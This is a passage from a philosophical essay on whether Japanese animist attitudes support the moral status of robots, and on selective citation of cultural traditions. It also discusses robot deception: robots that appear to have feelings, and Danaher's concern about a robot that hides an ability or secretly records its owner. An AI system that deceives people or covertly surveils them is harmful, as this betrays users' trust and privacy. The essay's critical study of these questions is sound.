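Japan is also an awkward counterexample because Boden and colleagues were mainly concerned with who is responsible for what a robot does. They suggested a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person could find out who was responsible. Someone who prays for a robot dog can agree with this and still hold the manufacturer responsible if the robot injures someone. A being can have moral status without being responsible for anything. Gunkel himself points out that nobody holds a dog responsible for barking at the postman, although it would be wrong for the postman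 to kick it. Even a sincere belief in robot souls would therefore conflict only with the claim that robots are nothing more than tools, and not with the British position on responsibility.

### From souls to moral status

To get from Japanese attitudes to the moral status of robots, someone would need an argument like this:

1. People in Japan credit robots with a soul or spirit.
2. To credit a thing with a spirit is to regard it as mattering morally for its own sake.
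3. If a whole culture regards a thing in this way, the thing has moral status, because the culture has either recognised that status or created it.
4. Robots therefore have moral status.

The surveys only partly support the premise about Japan, since they included no questions about whether robots have souls. Even if the premise were true, it would be doubtful that believing an object has a spirit leads people to give it moral regard. For example, a seamstress may thank her worn-out needles at a temple after using them all year, but she would have a reason to stop sewing if she thought it hurt them.

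Michael Dello-Iacovo, who interviewed Gunkel for the Sentience Institute, reports that in the institute's research, people who believed more strongly that AIs and robots can have spirits also tended to give them more moral consideration. This correlation makes the second premise more plausible as a claim about psychology, but it does not show that one belief includes the other. People who already care about robots may be more willing to say that robots have spirits, or a general tenderness toward objects may produce both attitudes.

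People can also give robots moral consideration for reasons other than the robots' own sake. Gunkel explains that Kate Darling adapts an argument from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people should not hurt animals because cruelty corrupts a person's character and sets a bad example. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter by Nyholm and colleagues (2023), describes two further positions. Robert Sparrow thinks that kicking a robot dog can reflect badly on a person, although treating one well cannot reflect well on anyone. Vincent Müller thinks that mistreating a robot may wrong an owner who is attached to it, but can no more wrong the robot than a pencil or a toaster. People in Japan who disapprove of kicking a robot could have any of these reasons.

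An animist might answer Müller that pencils and toasters have spirits too. Ito seems willing to go this far, since he questions whether people have the right to exploit "the environment, animals, tools, or robots". This is consistent, but it gives a robot the same moral claim as a hammer. People have to use up some objects to live, so a principle that protects every object can forbid waste or contempt but not use. A care home could not use it to decide whether switching off a robot is more serious than switching off a lamp. If Ito added that robots deserve more because they respond to people or may one day feel pain, he would be basing their special claim on the response or the pain rather than on a spirit.

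### What a belief in souls could be evidence for

Many philosophers think that a being has moral status because of properties such as sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Gunkel traces the extension of this view to animals back to Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether they can suffer rather than whether they can reason. On this view, a culture's belief that a robot is sentient cannot make it sentient and is at most evidence that it is.

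How good the evidence is depends on whether people would hold the belief anyway. Compare the probability that people in Japan would credit robots with souls if robots could feel, and the probability that they would do so if robots could not:

P(belief | robots can feel) ÷ P(belief | robots cannot feel)

If people would be equally likely to hold the belief whether or not robots can feel, learning that they hold it should not change anyone's estimate of whether robots can feel. The techno-animism thesis implies that the two probabilities are nearly equal. Its defenders trace the attitude to a time long before anyone built a robot. If they are right, it is not a response to anything inside robots, and the more successful the historical explanation is, the weaker the attitude is as evidence about them. Attributing the attitude to good design instead doesn't make it much stronger evidence, because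 an engineer can make a robot whimper without making it feel pain.

Okuno tried to reduce the difference between robots and animals. According to Kureha, Okuno concedes that people who feel loved by a pet robot may only be imagining it, but argues that people perceive minds in dogs and cats in the same one-sided way. Kureha replies that comparative psychologists and animal behaviour researchers have found ways to study animal minds, despite the difficulties, and have produced a body of results. An owner's impression that a dog is in pain can therefore be checked against evidence that does not depend on the owner's affection.

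There is no agreed test of this kind for robots. Nyholm reports that most authors doubt that current robots are sentient, although some think that future ones could be. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes a 1960 exchange about how to tell, in which the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie and then asking it whether it was a person. Another contributor, Watanabe, answered that a machine made of protein might be conscious but one made of vacuum tubes could not. His only argument was that this was obvious to "well-disciplined common sense". If a sceptic's appeal to common sense cannot settle whether a machine is conscious, an animist's appeal to it cannot either.

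### When relationships create moral status

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, thinks these difficulties count against basing moral status on properties at all. In Schroeder's summary, Coeckelbergh asks how anyone can know which property is enough for moral status, be certain that a being has it, or draw a sharp line between kinds of beings. He rejects the idea that moral status is "a kind of moral backpack attached to the entity" and asks instead how people should relate to the beings with which they already share a world.

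Gunkel reaches a similar position through the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. In Levinas's view, people have to respond to others before they know what goes on inside them. Levinas wrote about relationships between human beings and with God, and Gunkel acknowledges that applying this to machines is difficult. Gunkel's work has nonetheless been influential. In a keyword search of academic publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities, Harris found that more than a quarter of those not written by Gunkel mentioned him.

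On the relational view, people's attitudes toward a robot help to give it moral status, rather than just being evidence of some hidden property, so a factual mistake about those attitudes matters more. A relational philosopher who cited Paro's register to show that a community had welcomed a robot needs other evidence after learning that the register was a publicity gesture. The discovery makes no difference to someone who thinks moral status depends on sentience, because the register was never evidence that Paro could feel.

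Such mistakes are easy to make. Schroeder writes that the idea of robots acquiring Japanese civil status "became a reality", and he counts Paro as the first robot citizen, ahead of Sophia, a humanoid that Saudi Arabia named a citizen in 2017. He also quotes Robertson's 2014 article, which gives 17 September 2004 as the birth date in Paro's register. McCoy gave Paro's birthday as 7 November 2010, but that was the day the mayor granted the register. Nyholm, citing Kitano, repeats the broader claim that Japan adopted robots partly because of animism.

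Even if the facts about a culture are accurate, a relational philosopher has to explain which relationships count. If they are relationships between particular people and particular robots, national culture matters little. The AIBO whose owner ran to free it from a paper screen had such a relationship, while an unsold AIBO in a warehouse did not. An owner in Ohio could give a robot the same moral status as an owner in Osaka could. If the whole culture's attitude counts instead, a robot could gain or lose moral status by being shipped abroad.

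A defender might accept this result, since a person's legal rights also change at a border. But legal rights are partly conventional, whereas moral status is supposed to limit what people may do to a being regardless of what they have agreed. Gunkel says that how robots enter our moral and legal systems is "entirely ours to decide". Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the relational approach "neo-anthropocentric" in the title of his article in *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), and the label fits if human decisions determine moral status.

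On a more plausible version of this view, moral status depends on how people ought to relate to a robot, whatever they actually do. Coeckelbergh already frames his question this way, which helps to answer the charge of relativism. But surveys and funerals cannot establish how people ought to behave. The fact that some people in Japan treat robots as companions is not a reason for doing so, and the philosopher still needs to give one.

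It is also unclear what people could owe a robot for its own sake if, as Gunkel says, current technologies have no interests. He compares robots with mountains and rivers, which feel no pain but which people still have responsibilities for. Dello-Iacovo noticed that this argument seemed to depend on the effects on humans. Those effects may be good reasons to protect a river or a robot, but they do not show that either can be wronged.

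### Cultures that deny moral status to people

If a culture's attitude can give a robot moral status, it should also be able to deny that status to a human being. Slaveholding societies treated enslaved people as property, and those in power often thought this was right, but it still wronged the people they enslaved. Ito condemns slavery, so he cannot consistently hold that a society's prevailing attitude determines who has moral status.

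The obvious explanation of why slavery was wrong is that enslaved people could suffer and had lives of their own, whatever their owners thought. This explanation is based on what enslaved people were like. If the same standard applies to robots, their moral status depends on what robots are like, which Japanese attitudes cannot establish.

A relational philosopher could reply that the way people regard something can give it moral status but never take it away. Humans would then have moral status because of their properties, and robots could gain it by being welcomed. This avoids the worst result, but it gives up the claim that relationships should replace properties as the basis of moral status. It also means that mistaken beliefs could create new duties. If a village came to believe that repairs hurt its bridge, the bridge would gain a claim against being repaired. Such claims can compete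 with those of humans, as the title of Kamil Mamak's paper in the same collection shows: "Whether to Save a Robot or a Human".

Gunkel observes that people who already count morally decide whether to include others. His example is Mary Wollstonecraft, who had to address her argument for women's rights to men because men held the power. He is right about how groups win recognition. But Wollstonecraft argued that women were rational beings whom men were already treating unjustly. If men's agreement had created women's moral status, her complaint would have been false when she made it.

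### The tool view is not universal

The more modest conclusion, that nobody should assume everyone sees robots only as tools, is correct. In the Sentience Institute interview, Gunkel says AI ethics has relied on Western philosophy and Christianity, which he calls "not a universal position".

The view that robots are just tools is not universal even in the West, so citing Japan to show that people disagree with it risks a stereotype for no benefit. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott, who works in Sheffield, England, disagrees with the EPSRC principles. Schroeder quotes him as saying that robots combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities people once thought only complex organisms could have. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who also question the tool view, teach in Illinois and Vienna. Schroeder also cites the legal scholar Gunther Teubner, who says that the legal world of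 medieval and Renaissance Europe included spirits, gods and trees as well as human beings and their organisations.

Calling a view "not universal" can mean that some people reject it or that it is not true everywhere. Disagreement establishes only the first. People have disagreed about whether germs cause disease, but the causes of disease did not depend on what each country believed. Boden and colleagues can admit that many people see robots differently and still argue that a company should not be able to blame its machine. Schroeder reports a similar fear that people or companies might use legal personality for robots to shield themselves from liability. Critics who call that concern Western still have to answer it on its merits.

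The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends a version of the tool view that does not depend on how people currently see robots. According to Nyholm, she argues that we should build only robots that we can use as tools, and avoid building any that we would have obligations to. This is advice about design, and a culture that welcomed robots as companions might need it more than other cultures.

### Many traditions as evidence

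People who are unsure which moral theory is right might still treat other traditions as evidence. They could multiply the chance that a robot can be wronged by the seriousness of the wrong, then compare the result with the burden of treating the robot carefully. When the burden is small, even a small chance may justify careful treatment. If animists, Confucians and indigenous peoples all give moral standing to things that Western philosophers exclude, the chance that a robot can be wronged might seem larger than a Western philosopher would suppose.

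A culture's acceptance of robots can be some evidence that they have moral status. Western philosophers have no special access to moral truth, and a view that many thoughtful people have reached independently deserves some weight. But Kitano quotes Yoshida on the souls of tools, and Nyholm's chapter cites Kitano, so treating all three as independent sources for the same belief counts some of the evidence more than once.

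The traditions also have to support the same conclusion, and counting them all as arguments for robot rights would misrepresent them. Gunkel recommends learning from Ubuntu, a group of African philosophies that emphasise community, from indigenous ideas of kinship, and from Confucian scholars who write about robot "rites" instead of robot "rights". These scholars focus on what people and robots do together in social rituals, so someone could accept their proposal without thinking that a robot can be wronged. Gunkel also says that older indigenous traditions do not have the concept of rights.

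People can draw opposite recommendations from the same tradition. In Nyholm's summary, Chris Wareham starts from the Ubuntu idea that "we become persons through other persons" and concludes that robots can become persons too, if people treat them as persons and welcome them. Cindy Friedman uses Ubuntu to argue for caution. She says that people become fully human, meaning morally better, through relationships in which they show each other concern and solidarity. She argues that people cannot fully have such a relationship with a robot, so robots that displace human company would leave them fewer chances to develop morally. Anyone who uses Ubuntu as evidence has to compare these arguments, because citing the tradition by name supports neither conclusion.

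Animism is an especially weak guide under moral uncertainty because it gives as much reason to think a toaster can be wronged as to think a robot can. Anyone deciding how to treat an AI system needs evidence about that system. Harris suggests that moral consideration for sentient AI may help prevent large-scale suffering, but that reason applies only if the AI is sentient. An animist tradition that developed around trees and tools may offer a reason to be less wasteful, but it provides little evidence about which machines, if any, can suffer.

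### Would animism be good for society?

An attitude can be useful even if it provides no evidence about moral status, but Kureha finds that supporters of techno-animism are vague about its benefits. Okuno thinks treating humans, animals and machines as continuous could help with terrorism, war, environmental destruction, the excessive pursuit of efficiency and the control of individuals, all of which he attributes to a gap between people and machines. Kureha objects that these are very different problems, and that becoming fond of weapons is unlikely to prevent a war.

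A more realistic benefit is that people might resist useful robots less, which could help a country short of workers. Kureha grants that this is possible but says nobody knows how large the effect would be, since secure jobs may explain why factory robots were welcomed earlier. He also doubts that believing a robot has a mind would prevent abuse, because of a study of children by Nomura and colleagues.

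The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that people are coming to prefer undemanding conversations with robots, and that this makes them lonelier and less capable of empathy. Kureha does not think there is enough evidence of serious harm, and he notes reports that robots help people with dementia and autistic children. He also says many authors agree that robots should not replace human company. The effects probably depend on how people use the robots.

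Another objection is that robots deceive people by appearing to have feelings. Kureha replies that many people who treat a robot as if it had a mind say it has none when asked directly. They may be enjoying make-believe, as filmgoers do. But young children and people with dementia may really be deceived, so he wants parents and carers to take particular care with them. Nyholm cites the philosopher John Danaher, who is less worried about a robot that pretends to have an ability than about one that hides an ability it has. A robot dog that seems to love its owner may do no harm, but one that secretly records its owner is much more troubling.

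The danger of exploitation is harder to dismiss, because a robot, unlike an animal, is made by a company. In the EPSRC principles, Boden and colleagues gave the example of a manufacturer claiming that a robot has needs or desires, which its user would then have to pay an unfair amount to meet. They wanted robots to be recognizable as machines, and Kureha says that some companies already design social robots to be clearly tools. Praising people for seeing souls in robots would work against this effort.

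The same danger is a problem for the relational view. If affection can give a robot moral status, a company that designs a robot to attract affection can create duties for its customers and then charge them for fulfilling those duties. A safer view is that the company acquires duties to its customers. Nyholm cites the philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, who suggest that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, may have a responsibility not to delete it, because some users could see the deletion as killing a friend. The makers could have this responsibility even if the chatbot has no moral status.

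Kureha also fears that celebrating a "Japanese" attitude to robots can hide what is wrong with robotics in Japan. He cites Robertson's finding that roboticists tended to reproduce stereotypes of men's and women's roles when they gave their robots a gender, without noticing that they risked reinforcing them. When she raised the subject of women's work, some cut her off by saying that this was a Western way of thinking. They used the contrast between Japan and the West, which sounds respectful of cultural difference in Gunkel's argument, to avoid a question about women in Japan.

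Kureha thinks that almost everyone treats robots as if they were alive to some extent and that this is usually harmless. He therefore sees no need for people to stop, and thinks it is enough to deal with particular problems as they arise. He concludes only that a habit that needs such precautions does not deserve unqualified praise.

Kureha also advises Japanese roboticists to stop promoting techno-animism, even if it seems to be good publicity. Many Japanese parents who disliked video games accepted a poorly supported theory that games damage the brain. He expects that, as social robots spread, people who dislike them may accept equally weak claims that robots are harmful. Roboticists will then need to ask the public for evidence, which will be awkward if they have been making unsupported claims about the Japanese soul.

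## When does citing a tradition become cherry-picking?

Citing a tradition becomes cherry-picking when a writer starts with a conclusion, collects the passages that agree with it and leaves out those that don't. A writer can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, and several writers can do it together if each copies an example from the last. It is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because every quotation may be genuine, so a reader who checks them all may still come away with a false idea of what the tradition holds.

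One agreeable passage from a large tradition is very weak evidence of what the tradition holds. Suppose that 500 texts discuss how people should treat things, and that each has a one per cent chance of containing a line that sounds friendly to robots. Someone who searches them all will almost certainly find such a line (the chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent), even if most of the texts are indifferent or hostile. To judge the tradition as a whole, a reader would need to know how many texts the writer looked at and what the others said.

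Selective citation is also unfair to the people who belong to the tradition. Outsiders credit them with an opinion they may not hold and overlook their disagreements with one another. A collection of quotations about spirits in tools leaves out the researchers MacDorman's team met, who cited Shinto without admitting to any belief in it. If the collection comes to define the tradition, a Japanese engineer who thinks that a robot is only a machine may seem less Japanese.

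### The robot priest of Yokohama

The robot priest at the Yokohama cemetery entered the academic literature through a chain of citations. Hills (1993), the journalist who interviewed its makers, reported in the Sydney Morning Herald that each client's date of death would be entered into a computer, and that every year the robot would descend hydraulically from an attic and say sutras for half an hour. The chapel's curator, Tōru Sakurai, told Hills that the robot was there to promote the cemetery. The chapel also had tables and benches that rose and sank hydraulically, and a funeral using such facilities could add A$100,000 or more to a client's bill. About 200 grave sites had sold since the chapel opened the previous October.

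*Colors* magazine called the robot a "Buddhist Monk Machine" in the same year. Geraci took the example from the magazine for *Spiritual robots* (2006), an article in *Theology and Science*. Jensen and Blok then took it from Geraci for *Techno-animism in Japan* (2013). Gygi, who traced these steps, jokes that the later authors had to dress the machine in the robes of a Shinto priest.

The caption to Hills's photograph complicates that joke, because it lists the robot's rites as those of seven Buddhist sects, Shinto and two Christian faiths. Gygi quotes the article but does not mention the caption, so his own account is slightly selective. Still, the caption is weak evidence for the Shinto reading, since only one of the ten rites was Shinto. Two were Christian, so the robot would be better evidence for Christian techno-animism, which nobody has proposed. According to Tricycle's *Arizona Update*,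 a page of short news items, the robot belonged to no sect and offered this range of rites because the cemetery wanted more clients.

Buddhist ritual machines are a closer religious precedent for chanting robots than kami in rocks. Another Tricycle article describes a long tradition of such machines, including mechanised Tibetan prayer wheels and solar-powered lamps that recite a mantra at gravestones. A robot can chant without having a soul, just as a prayer wheel can work without one.

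A later case would have been better evidence for the techno-animists. In the 1990s, Trends in Japan, an English-language digest of Japanese news, reported on a mechanical priest at Hotoku-ji, a temple in Kakogawa. People there had come to see it as the temple's mascot and asked where it was when it went for repairs. A neighbouring Shinto shrine had also installed a robot. But some observers attributed the robots' success to the humour and creativity of people in the Kansai region, which replaces a national stereotype with a regional one.

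Hills's interview also has limits. Sakurai was selling graves and so had good reason to talk about convenience, and the families who bought them may have felt that the robot was more than a machine. Hills found out why the cemetery wanted the robot, which is enough to show that the later authors misdescribed the project, but did not establish what the mourners thought.

### The ceremonies that stopped

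Geraci's discussion of factories raises a different problem, because he includes the fact that complicates his claim. In passages six pages apart, both quoted by Gygi, Geraci claims that Shinto makes robots sacred and reports that factories had stopped consecrating them, concluding that "'animism' disappeared from the workplace".

The two passages are hard to reconcile, but Geraci could answer that a belief can outlast a ceremony. A shipyard may hold a grand launch for the first ship of a class and a small one for the twentieth without anyone there changing their mind about ships. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the ceremonies were never good evidence of the belief. A writer who treats the ceremonies as support for the theory has to count it as evidence against the theory when factories stop holding them. Geraci reported the contrary evidence but kept the general claim, so later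 authors can easily quote the earlier page without learning of the problem.

### What Jensen and Blok were trying to do

*Techno-animism in Japan*, by Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok, presents its cases as "sites of theoretical experimentation" on the work of Bruno Latour. Latour, a French thinker, argued that modern people had never really separated nature from society, and his approach, actor-network theory, treats things as well as people as participants in social life. Jensen and Blok thought his frame of reference was European and Catholic. They wanted to see what the theory would look like with Shinto material in it, not to find out what most people in Japan think. They also hoped to trace techno-animist thinking in both "East" and "West", so they were not claiming that only Japan has it.

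Jensen and Blok also tried to avoid making claims about belief. According to Gygi, they borrowed the word "cosmogram" from the historian of science John Tresch. A cosmogram is a concrete model of the universe, such as a building or a diagram, that members of a society can all point to, whereas a cosmology exists in people's heads. Scholars can therefore discuss a shrine or a robot as a cosmogram without guessing what anyone believes. Gygi agrees with Jensen and Blok that Japanese culture is not fixed, and that scholars too readily use "belief" to assign mental states to other people.

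The best defence of the article is therefore that it uses Japan as a source of ideas. A theorist can learn something from an imaginary society, so an inaccurate account of a robot priest might be as useful as an accurate one. If a reader better understands how objects shape collective life, what the curator in Yokohama had in mind may not matter much.

This defence would work if Jensen and Blok had invented their examples, but they chose real ones, which are interesting because somebody is said to live this way. Calling an example "Shinto" is also a factual claim that can be wrong. Another of their examples is the memorial services that primatology laboratories hold for monkeys, which Gygi says are clearly Buddhist in form. He adds that religions in Japan are so often mixed that nobody should call anything a Shinto cosmogram.

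Gygi's most serious charge is that Jensen and Blok carefully selected their materials to recover a Shinto free of its association with fascism and militarism. This weakens their experiment as well as their history. They were interested in the "enchanting and enabling powers" of things, and the period when the state used shrines and rites to demand loyalty is evidence of what happens when sacred objects have a share in public life. By excluding it in advance, they removed the evidence that would be hardest to explain with their theory.

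### When the tradition arrives late

Publication dates can help show whether a tradition influenced an author. If a philosopher published a conclusion and cited Asian thought in support of it only years later, Asian thought was not the original reason for it.

Two philosophers of technology are good cases for this test. Luciano Floridi holds in his information ethics that everything that exists, considered as information, has at least minimal moral worth, which would include robots. His theory has parallels in Asian traditions, but he said he had not planned them. David Gunkel's *The Machine Question* (2012) makes its case without Asian philosophy, but his *Robot Rights* (2018) and his work from 2020 use it.

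Floridi's admission counts in his favour, since he did not claim a source he had not used. Unplanned agreement can be better evidence than borrowing, because people who reach an answer separately are less likely to have made the same mistake. But anyone who lists parallels has been looking for them, and the differences also matter. For example, many Buddhists hold that nothing has a lasting nature of its own. They could agree with Floridi that people should treat things with care and still reject his reason, that each thing has some worth in itself.

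The dates of Gunkel's writings show that he could argue for taking the moral status of machines seriously without drawing on Asian traditions. They do not show bad faith, because people may cite something late for innocent reasons, such as not having read it earlier. Harris found that researchers on AI rights often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. For example, the philosopher Steve Petersen called the ethics of robot servitude "strangely neglected" in 2007, but he had missed Floridi's information ethics and most of the earlier writing on legal rights for artificial entities. It isn't surprising that specialists who overlook English-language work on their own subject also overlook Confucian philosophy.

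People's ties to a tradition can also change. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, Masahiro Mori says he became intensely interested in Buddhism only around the time of the think tank he founded in 1970. The Heart Sutra then became part of his daily life. He chanted it while gargling in the morning, while stamping documents and when he was about to lose his temper while driving. This daily practice suggests that he was not just adding Buddhism to his robotics for decoration, as a critic who went only by the dates might suspect.

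Another reason not to treat late citation as proof of bad faith is that a philosopher who had overlooked Asia could then never correct the omission. It is more useful to ask what changed after the philosopher read the new material. Gunkel's case is mixed. He had already turned to Levinas for an alternative to judging machines by their properties, and his later sources mostly support that approach. But the Confucian proposal to speak of robot "rites" instead of rights challenges the terms he began with, and he still recommends it to readers.

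### The same argument about nature

Environmental philosophers had this dispute decades earlier. In the late 1960s the American historian Lynn White blamed the ecological crisis on the Judeo-Christian teaching that humans should rule nature. In 1974 Masao Watanabe contrasted a Western view of humans as nature's rulers with a Japanese view of humans as part of nature. Kureha traces the popular idea of Japanese harmony with nature to White and Watanabe. He names Takeshi Umehara and the anthropologist Keiji Iwata among those who then praised animism as an alternative to monotheism.

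White was more careful than many who cited him. He doubted that Zen Buddhism would take root in the West, and he proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists. Francis was a counterexample from within the tradition White was criticising, and selective citation leaves such counterexamples out.

By the 1980s, philosophers were searching Asian traditions for an environmental ethic. Gerald Larson, a scholar of Indian philosophy, warned against looking there for "conceptual resources". The phrase makes Asian ideas sound like ore that Western thinkers can dig up and process at home for their own purposes. An idea extracted this way loses the arguments and practices that gave it its meaning. The metaphor was especially unfortunate for environmentalists, who were trying to stop people from seeing the world as a stock of raw materials.

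Ian Harris, a scholar of Buddhism, doubted that the religion's classical teachings support modern environmentalism. Buddhists have long taught compassion for animals, but also that everything in the world is impermanent and that the goal is release from it. These teachings give them no obvious reason to preserve a species or a landscape. Modern Buddhists can still be sincere environmentalists, but some of their reasons are probably modern. Arguments from Buddhism to robots have a similar gap, because compassion for beings that suffer is a reason to spare a robot only if the robot can suffer.

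Morioka called the Japanese version of this thinking econationalism. It offers the nation's own tradition as the solution. In Kureha's summary, Morioka objected that the division into a West that favours technology and an East that favours nature is crude. He also objected that European and American environmental thinkers had been recommending coexistence with nature for 200 years, so there is no reason to call the idea Japanese. Kureha also cites the philosopher of religion Hiromasa Mase, who points out that Japan has damaged its environment more severely than Western countries since it modernised. Mase suggests that people in Japan appreciated nature aesthetically and did not see its destruction as a moral problem. His explanation is a guess about a whole nation and needs the same caution as the claims he is answering. But it does point to a mistake White's readers often made, which was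 to infer how people behave from what their religion teaches.

Kureha's comparison of econationalism with the techno-animism thesis fits Japanese authors such as Okuno, who offer their own tradition to the world. Larson's warning better fits foreign theorists, who look to Japan for something they feel is missing at home. Both groups have usually decided what the tradition is good for before reading much of it.

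### Living together, and dying together

Japanese authors who write about harmony with nature or robots often use the word *kyōsei*, "living together". Kureha notes that even the usual Japanese name for a society in which humans and machines coexist contains this word. He does not consider the name neutral, because it implies that robots are alive.

Writers on robots seldom mention that wartime propagandists paired *kyōsei* with *kyōshi*, "dying together", to persuade people to sacrifice themselves for the nation. Philosophers today often use the word in nearly the opposite sense, to mean fair and equal relations with women, disabled people and ethnic minorities, and sometimes with animals and machines. They also use the idea to criticise the subordination of individuals to the state.

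People can reclaim a word, so the wartime slogan does not discredit this later use. But a writer who presents *kyōsei* as timeless Japanese wisdom about robots omits the example a critic would most want to discuss. An appeal to harmony can be a demand for obedience, as it was in the slogan, so it matters who is to live with whom and on what terms.

African philosophers have had a similar argument about ubuntu. In 2013 Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi announced "the end of ubuntu", arguing that it suited small, close-knit communities and that an elite in South Africa had revived it for its own purposes. Thaddeus Metz replied that serious work on ubuntu was only beginning. He thinks a philosopher can build a moral theory from ideas about community and defend it by argument, however politicians have used the word. This is a good reply for anyone who offers the theory on its merits,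 but it is less help to someone who says Africans already live by ubuntu and treats that as a reason to accept it, because Matolino and Kwindingwi dispute that Africans do live by it.

### Three replies to the charge

Selecting from a tradition becomes a problem when the writer presents the selected part as what a people or a religion believes. Philosophers who cite other traditions can rightly reply that every philosopher selects. People who quote Immanuel Kant on respect for persons rarely accept everything he wrote about punishment, and nobody accuses them of misrepresenting Germany. But they also do not claim that Kant's views explain why Germans respect persons.

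A writer can avoid cherry-picking by presenting a theory as a new reconstruction and stating which parts of the tradition it uses and which it leaves out. Gunkel comes close to this when he acknowledges that Levinas's ideas are difficult to apply to machines. Readers can then judge the argument without having to settle what Levinas would have thought of robots. Writers are equally free to reconstruct Buddhist or Shinto ideas. But a theory presented this way cannot also claim the authority of the tradition, since it may be one that no earlier Buddhist held.

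The most persuasive reply is that if philosophers stopped citing Japanese thought for fear of getting it wrong, Western assumptions would remain in place without anyone having defended them. McStay (2021), in *Emotional AI, Ethics, and Japanese Spice*, points out that even Japan's official principles for AI have a Western flavour. A government council chose dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability as its core values, and Japanese experts drew extensively on documents from Britain, the European Union and the United States.

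That is a good reason to read more widely, but it doesn't excuse selective citation, which also leaves Western assumptions in place. A writer who keeps only the Japanese passages that support a conclusion already popular in Europe is using that conclusion to decide which parts of Japanese thought count.

### Japanese philosophers as spices

McStay's own article is a useful test because he takes more care than most. It concerns emotional AI, systems that try to infer people's feelings from their faces, voices or gestures. He explores what Japan could contribute to the ethics of such systems through four post-1868 philosophers: Yukichi Fukuzawa, Amane Nishi, Kitarō Nishida and Tetsurō Watsuji. He draws four values from their work (community, wholeness, sincerity and heart) and calls them "spices". The metaphor comes from the legal scholar Hiroshi Miyashita, who wrote that Japan had adopted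 the European idea of human dignity and added spices of its own.

Much of this is good practice. McStay names particular thinkers and says when they wrote and which Western authors they had read. He calls attempts to essentialise Japanese values "oversimplistic" and warns against contrasting Western individualism with Eastern collectivism. He quotes official figures in which 69.0% of the population practises Shinto and 66.7% Buddhism, so many people must practise both. He declines to argue that there are spirits in things, and he recognises that companies have a commercial interest in machines that seem to have personalities.

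He also reports contrary texts, but they have little effect on his list. Fukuzawa blamed Chinese philosophy for Japan's shortcomings and criticised the Shinto idea that a soul animates an object. Nishi went abroad in the 1860s and came back with the ideas of Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill. Yet none of the four spices comes from Fukuzawa or Nishi. The value of sincerity rests largely on a saying of Confucius, and the value of heart draws on the animism that Fukuzawa rejected.

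McStay could reply that AI policy already includes their liberalism, since he wants to keep its liberal core. But then a Japanese idea counts as "spice" only if it differs from what Europeans already think. A Japanese philosopher who agreed with Mill would contribute nothing distinctive, however influential he was in Japan. This test makes Japanese thought look more foreign than it was, even when the author using it is trying to avoid stereotypes.

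McStay also keeps his recommendation in two places where Nishida seems to contradict modern data protection. Nishida based privacy on property, which McStay says is an unpopular view among European privacy scholars. McStay suggests reading him instead as looking for a practical way to give a person's inner life an objective right. Nishida also wrote that there is "neither 'good' nor 'evil'", and McStay admits that ethics inspired by Zen fits badly with fixed human rights, but he treats this as an opportunity to advance human rights. Both readings may be defensible. On wholeness, McStay recommends that automated judgments make clear how little context they rest on, and he concedes that this partly restates the general demand for transparency.

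Watsuji is more important to the argument. He held that ethics begins between people rather than in the individual mind. McStay uses this to argue that privacy can belong to groups. A system that reads the mood of a crowd might harm the people in it even if it never identifies anyone, and laws that protect only personal data could miss that harm.

However, McStay also says that, for Watsuji, the state does not decide what is ethical, and he leaves out the war, when Watsuji ranked the state above all other human communities. McStay cites an essay on Nishida from a volume about Zen, the Kyoto School (the group of philosophers around Nishida) and "the question of nationalism", but he does not discuss that question either. The omission matters because he proposes giving communities more say over the monitoring of emotions. The obvious worry is what a community may demand of its own members, and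 wartime Japan is the case to examine.

McStay also cites the philosophers for a purpose that doesn't require them to prove anything. Following the legal scholar Akihiko Morita, he argues that each region should be able to justify human rights in its own terms, so that officials and citizens treat them as their own rather than as foreign rules. A tradition can legitimately help people accept a norm that has other support. Whether these four philosophers would do so depends on how people in Japan see them today, and even a civil servant in Tokyo may find Nishida remote.

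### Checks for writers and readers

Most of these faults are easy to find before publication. A writer can start by looking for the strongest contrary text, citing it and saying what it changes. Someone who cites Japanese folklore to support respect for tools should also mention the tools that come back for revenge, and explain why the friendly customs are a better guide. Geraci's article shows why mentioning contrary evidence is not enough if the general claim stays the same.

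Naming the school, author and period also helps. "Shinto teaches that robots have spirits" sounds like a doctrine, but the source may be a 1973 lecture by Umesao or a blessing that two priests gave at one factory. Including these details narrows the claim, makes it easier to check and shows readers how recent it is.

Living practitioners can correct mistakes that texts cannot, as the makers of the robot priest could have done for anyone who asked. But practitioners disagree with one another, and a writer can cherry-pick them as easily as texts. Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, proposes treating AI as a fellow member of a "we" that can also include bicycles, roads and stones. He recognises that such a "we" can become totalitarian, hostile to outsiders and oppressive to its own members, and says that all members have a duty to prevent this. Critics object that this duty would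 fall on the victims as well, and that he says little about animals or women. A writer who spoke only to Deguchi might report that Japanese philosophy welcomes AI as a companion, without mentioning that his view is disputed.

The most revealing check is whether a writer would change their mind if the tradition had taught the opposite. For example, a writer might cite Shinto in favour of respecting robots, and historians might then find that Shinto priests had always denied that tools have spirits. If that finding would change the writer's mind, the tradition is part of the evidence, and the writer has to describe it accurately. If it would not, the tradition is only an illustration, and the writer should say so and give the reason that actually supports the conclusion.
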